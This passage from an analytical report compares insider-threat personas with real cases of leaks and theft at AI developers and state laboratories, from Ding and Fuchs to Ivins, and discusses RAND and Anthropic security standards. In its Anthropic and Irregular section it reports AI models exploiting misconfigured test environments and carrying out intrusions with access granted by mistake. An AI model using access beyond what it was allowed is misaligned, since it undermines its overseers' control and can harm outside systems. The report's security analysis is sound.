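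The misconfiguration was on Irregular's side, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places it "inside a third-party evaluation environment". But Irregular and Anthropic seem to have shared responsibility, since Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between them. Neither company knew that the machines were online. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a researcher at either company knowingly broke a rule.

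### Scientists at state laboratories

Governments have employed highly trusted researchers for much longer than AI developers have, so more government cases have had time to come to light.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was already a committed communist when he joined Britain's atomic weapons project in 1941. He soon offered its secrets to the Soviet Union, and he continued spying at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and then at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where he headed theoretical physics. MI5, the British security service, cleared him more than once. He confessed in January 1950, pleaded guilty and received a 14-year sentence.

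Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when Los Alamos recruited him. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet contacts and offered them information about the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because the main evidence came from decrypted Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret. After the US published those messages in the 1990s, Hall explained that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons.

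Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. The Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that he alone had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

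In a more recent case from commercial defence research, an engineer named Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received a 46-month sentence, according to the US Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, and the stolen technology included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches.

### The cases against the personas

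| Case | Status | Closest persona | Main problem with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, appealing; espionage verdicts overturned | Malicious insider | He had business partners, but it's unclear whether any of them wanted Google's files |
| Li, xAI | Allegations | Lone wolf | He was about to join a competitor |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI | Employer's allegations; Aschenbrenner disputes them | Goof | Aschenbrenner says the sharing was normal practice |
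| Researchers at Microsoft | Confirmed by the company | Mistaken insider | Gartner's four personas have no such type |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Confirmed by Anthropic | Feckless third party | Both companies misunderstood the setup |
| Fuchs | Guilty plea | Collaborator | Nobody had to recruit him |
| Hall | Never charged; decrypted messages and his own later statements | Collaborator | Nobody had to recruit him |
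| Ivins | Official conclusion, never tried | Lone wolf | The alleged motive was partly to protect his own research |
| Gong | Guilty plea | Malicious insider | The theft count doesn't show whether an outsider took part |

Almost every case can be matched, at least loosely, to one of four or five broad types. These labels are least helpful for understanding motive and the role of outsiders.

### Collaborators, lone wolves and disgruntled employees

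Collaborators clearly occur among research staff, but Fuchs and Hall both approached Soviet intelligence themselves. Neither fits Verizon's "inside agent" persona, an insider whom outsiders recruit or bribe. An employer that watched only for recruiters approaching its scientists would have missed both men.

Ding's case shows how hard it is to tell collaborators from lone wolves, even after a trial. The emails from the Beijing start-up began 23 days after his first upload, which suggests that he may have started alone. But Reuters reports that, according to prosecutors, the company was already courting him when the thefts began. They could easily have had earlier conversations that left no email. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not think the evidence proved deliberate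 collusion with China's government. If the judge is right, Ding was much less like Greg Chung, IBM's example of a collaborator, than the original verdict implied.

The lone wolf persona fits Li only if xAI's allegations are true, and Ivins only if the Department of Justice was right. OpenAI, Li's future employer, was an obvious outsider who could have benefited, but Courthouse News reports that Judge Rita Lin found xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced xAI's former employees to steal. Whether Li fits the persona depends on what passed between him and OpenAI, which can't be determined from his downloads.

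The disgruntled saboteur persona has one possible match at an AI developer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It called reports of enormous losses exaggerated, and Chinese media later reported that the company was suing the intern for eight million yuan, roughly $1.1 million. This is the employer's accusation, and an intern is hardly a highly trusted insider, but someone who can alter a training run can do damage without much seniority. Neither Ding nor Li is known to have had a grudge. xAI says it helped Li sell shares because it valued him and wanted to keep him.

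### The low-level thief with a second income

According to figures that IBM attributes to Gartner, most malicious insiders want a second income and few hold leadership roles. None of these research cases closely matches that description.

Ding comes nearest. The Wire China (2026) calls him a "moonlighter" and describes his hope of becoming a successful entrepreneur. The Beijing job would have paid about $178,000 a year before bonuses and stock, but this was a salary for a second job, not payment for stolen files. He was also trying to build his own company. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The convictions don't contradict this, since someone can steal a trade secret without selling it.

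Li had just received about $7 million, so a modest extra income is an unlikely motive, though greed is still possible. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from political conviction. The second-income persona therefore appears in these cases only in an altered form, as a researcher who wants a larger role or a company of his own. The original version may be more common among contractors and support staff, who have less to lose and often earn much less.

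An employer watching for debt and unexplained spending might catch someone selling data, but wouldn't have caught Ding. An undeclared directorship or an appearance at an investor conference would have been better evidence, and the conference appearance led Google to his earlier uploads.

### Goofs and ordinary research practice

Researchers regularly do things that look like rule-breaking to a security team. They share drafts for comments, publish code and data, and keep copies of their work to show what they have done. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he shared a draft for comments and OpenAI treated it as a leak. Gartner's "goof" is an employee who has decided that the rules don't apply to him. Whether Aschenbrenner was one depends on whether OpenAI enforced its rule before his case, because an employee who does what all his colleagues do, with managers' knowledge, has not made that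 decision.

Ding's lawyers used a version of this argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), one told the jury that the company and prosecutors were turning employee rules into criminal laws, and that being a bad employee "is not a crime". In effect, they presented him as a goof at worst. The jury disagreed, and the judge upheld the theft verdicts. Ding differs from a careless colleague mostly in his concealment: the converted notes, the false statement about deletion and the two companies he never mentioned. An honest researcher who kept copies of design notes might have uploaded many of the same files.

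The clearest goof in the Ding case is another employee. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance on three days when Ding was in China, according to the US Department of Justice. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this to make it seem he was at the office. Nothing suggests that the colleague knew about the stolen files. The small favour broke an obvious rule and helped to hide an absence that Google had good reason to know about.

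Goofs therefore do occur among research staff. A security team that wants fewer of them has to find out which rules researchers routinely ignore and then enforce or change those rules, rather than just label the one employee who gets caught.

### Employees who don't know the policy

IBM's version of the goof can include employees who don't know the rules, but none of the researchers known to have been accused of taking secrets seems to fit that description. Google required Ding to sign a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct and to take security training. xAI says it required Li to sign similar terms, and that employees with access to sensitive data had to pass an assessment after their training. Employers have an interest in stressing these measures, because a company that sues over trade secrets must show that it tried to protect them, but neither man could plausibly claim that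 he was never told the rules.

The researchers at Microsoft misunderstood what their link allowed, a mistake they could have made even if they knew the company's policy thoroughly. They published the link in 2020 and, when it was due to expire in 2021, extended it to 2051. Anthropic and Irregular made a comparable mistake about whether a test machine was online. Both cases involve mistaken insiders in MITRE's sense, who were wrong about the state of a system rather than about a rule.

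Another policy reminder would do little for such people. Storage links that expire within days, or that open only one folder by default, would have limited the damage at Microsoft even if nobody noticed the error. Anthropic's response also relies on checks of the systems themselves. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, outside testers must now verify isolation each time they run a test and keep cyber tests offline by default.

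### Pawns and stolen logins

No public case in this group involves an outsider tricking a researcher at an AI developer into handing over important research, but outsiders have tried. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees, and that the company's defences had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

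The absence of a successful case is surprising if researchers are like other employees. At UC San Diego Health, more than half the staff clicked on at least one simulated phishing link within eight months. AI researchers may be better at recognising such messages, or their employers may block more of them or limit what a stolen password can open. Pawns may also be missing from these cases because trade secret suits and prosecutions name the person who took the files, and an employee who was only deceived has usually committed no offence. A company that finds such a case can reset the password without disclosing the incident.

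### Careless third parties and outside evaluators

Irregular's misconfigured test environment fits Verizon's "feckless third party" persona fairly closely, but that name puts all the blame on the partner. Anthropic wrote the test instructions and relied on a setup that it had evidently misunderstood. eSecurity Planet adds that Anthropic also found several misconfigurations in its own internal test environments, which its models had exploited without compromising any outside system.

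The personas also don't cover software. A model carried out the intrusions, using access that people had given it by mistake. The practitioners Kennedy interviewed thought an AI system could become an insider, and these incidents give their view some support. A person is still responsible for the configuration, but a scheme that covers only people would classify the event as a case of a careless partner and omit the model's role.

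Evaluators who work inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's are harder to classify than suppliers. They may read internal documents and test unreleased models, so they have a researcher's opportunities to make mistakes or take information. But they work for someone else, and their value depends on that independence. A developer that discouraged them from publishing awkward findings would defeat the purpose of inviting them. Whether a disclosure is a legitimate report or a leak therefore depends on their contract, not on their classification as third parties. The contract should settle in advance what they may publish and who may ask for redactions.

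### The researcher who regards the work as their own

CERT's researchers suspected that many thieves of intellectual property felt entitled to it. Scientists are especially likely to identify with their results, because they build careers on them and future employers will want to know about them. Ding appealed to this idea when he told Google that he wanted evidence of his own work. His explanation deserves some scepticism, because he gave it after Google had caught him and while he was hiding the rest of the files. But a company should expect to hear the same explanation from honest employees.

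Ivins may be a more extreme example. The Department of Justice argued that he was worried about the future of the anthrax vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on, and that the attacks revived interest in it. If so, he was trying to save his work rather than take it elsewhere, a motive that neither "disgruntled" nor "personal gain" describes well.

None of the four main schemes has a persona for researchers who feel this sense of ownership. They might respond to measures that would have no effect on a spy, such as a clear rule about what departing researchers may keep, a list of projects they can describe in public, and credit for unpublished work. These measures are inexpensive and would also make it harder for a thief to claim that he was only saving a portfolio.

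### The person who discloses on principle

Gartner's scheme classes Edward Snowden as a lone wolf because he acted without an outsider. Hall, by his own account, also acted on principle, but he approached a foreign state, so the scheme counts him as a collaborator. It therefore separates two people with related motives and groups each of them with thieves. VISTA's "hero" and the activist in Intel's field guide fit these cases better.

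An employer might regard some people as threats even though they have disclosed nothing outside the company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now leads an AI safety think tank. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about the risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A court has yet to decide whether he is right. If he is, the company did harm by firing him, and treating him as an insider threat would have made it worse.

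Insider personas need to distinguish at least four acts: warning managers, reporting to a regulator, leaking to the press and passing secrets to a foreign state. The law may protect the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to managers or the authorities. A persona called "the idealist" would do more harm than good if it led a company to monitor the employees most likely to use that protection.

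### The senior person who can approve their own access

The most senior staff in a research organisation may control what they themselves can reach, although persona schemes generally assume that someone else does. Ivins looked after the flask of anthrax spores that investigators identified as the source of the attack material, and he advised the investigation before he became its main suspect. Fuchs took part in a 1947 conference at which Britain, the United States and Canada discussed which wartime atomic research to declassify, which put him in a position to help decide what counted as a secret.

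No public case shows a senior researcher at an AI developer approving their own access in order to steal. Li's alleged position was similar in one respect, because an early engineer at a company of 20 can end up with access to almost everything without anyone deciding he should have it. The sensible control is to require a second person's approval for access to the most sensitive assets, with no exception for founders or heads of research. This would work whatever the senior person's persona.

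### Knowledge carried in memory

In June 1945, Fuchs gave his courier a description and sketch of the plutonium bomb that he had produced himself. Monitoring copied documents would not have prevented this, because he understood the design well enough to explain it. AI research has the same weakness, since a researcher who remembers which training method failed can save a competitor months of work without taking a file.

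Staff can legally take much of what they know to a competitor. Courthouse News reports that eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that nearly all went to OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI twice, the second time without permission to revise it. She held that asking a new hire to discuss past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). California also does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

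The restraining order against Li has the same limit. It would have let him resume work on generative AI for a competitor once xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, even though he would still have remembered much about how xAI trained Grok. The order still barred him from disclosing confidential information, but compliance is much harder to check for memories than for files. A persona scheme based on logged incidents will rarely include an insider who leaves with only what they remember, and that insider may have done nothing wrong.

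### How RAND and AI developers describe insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, covers how to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The report sorts attackers into five levels by resources and skill, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. Insiders appear mostly at the third level, together with criminal gangs. RAND mentions disgruntled employees but does not try to explain insiders' personalities. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and setting up an insider-threat programme.

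This has a practical advantage over personas because a company can count the people who can copy its weights, but not its future lone wolves. However, a single level covers people with very different opportunities. An engineer who maintains the storage system poses a different problem from an equally angry employee with no access to the weights. RAND deals with this through its controls on access, not its categories of attacker.

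Anthropic also defines its most important type of insider by access. Its "ASL-3" protections are security and deployment measures for more capable models. About a week before activating them in May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request more access.

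"Sophisticated" is an odd word for the insider Anthropic excluded, since the definition requires no special skill and such a person could be clumsy. DTEX's "super malicious insider", who knows how to hide, is sophisticated in the ordinary sense. A large share of an AI developer's research staff may need the kind of access the definition describes, so the exclusion could cover many of the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop these people, but it also did not claim that they were harmless or that it had no controls on them.

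Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026, so the definition shows what the company was prepared to promise in May 2025, not its current standard. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels when it recommends how strongly to protect a model. Neither framework relies on the pawn, goof or lone wolf personas.

Google's monitoring, as the US Department of Justice describes it, also focuses on access and events. Google logged file transfers, limited the network access of employees travelling to certain countries and compared login locations with the use of entry badges. If someone entered an American office while their account was active abroad, the system would raise an alarm. These checks don't depend on whether the employee is greedy, careless or loyal to another country. Google still took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, so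 describing insiders by access doesn't solve the problem of detecting them.

### Why missing cases prove little

Several personas have no known counterpart among research staff at AI developers. Careful hiring and high pay may have prevented such cases, but their absence could also be luck, because the group is small.

Suppose that 1,000 research staff work at a group of AI developers for five years, which makes 5,000 person-years, and that there are no cases of low-level theft for a second income. If each person has the same yearly chance *p* of committing such a theft, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

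(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006

The data are therefore still consistent with a rate as high as about 6 thefts per 10,000 people a year. At that rate, the group would expect three thefts in five years, with about a 1 in 20 chance of none. Three thefts of a leading AI model could be a catastrophe for the companies. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 person-years without a theft.

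This calculation assumes that employers discover and publicly report every theft. If they report only a quarter, the upper limit for the true rate rises to about 24 in 10,000. The number of person-years is also an assumption, since no public register records AI research staff and their years of access.

The table of known cases has the same difficulty. If pawns caused a quarter of all insider incidents at AI developers, five randomly chosen incidents would include no pawn about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). The table's five entries for AI developers are the incidents that reached a court, a newspaper or a company blog, so they are not a random sample.

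Vetting probably removes some personas. A check of criminal records and finances could exclude people with a history of theft or serious debt, which may be one reason the low-level thief is missing. But vetting works badly on people without a record and on those who change later. There was little to discover about Hall at 18. Vetting also failed with Fuchs and Ivins because the people responsible for it did not act on warnings. The British authorities had an early report that Fuchs was a communist and employed him anyway. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that reviewed Ivins's records concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance.

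The known cases also took very different lengths of time to discover:

| Case | Time from first act to discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Li, as alleged | 17 days | Routine review of security logs |
| Anthropic and Irregular | About three months | Review of old test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI |
| Ding | 19 months | Google learned of his conference appearance |
| Microsoft | Almost three years | Outside security researchers |
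| Hall | More than five years | Decrypted Soviet messages |
| Fuchs | About eight years | Decrypted Soviet messages |

Routine monitoring detected the original act in only one of the six cases. These delays also come only from cases that were eventually discovered. A researcher who began copying files in early 2025 using Ding's methods and stayed away from conferences might still be undiscovered in late 2026, and a researcher who shared information only by talking might never be discovered.

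Even a discovered case may stay private. The public learned about the OpenAI dismissals from journalists. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company told its staff but not the public, the New York Times reported the following year. Employers can have good reasons for silence, such as fairness to someone they can't prove guilty. But private settlements and quiet resignations hide the cases that would show whether a missing persona is rare or just unreported.
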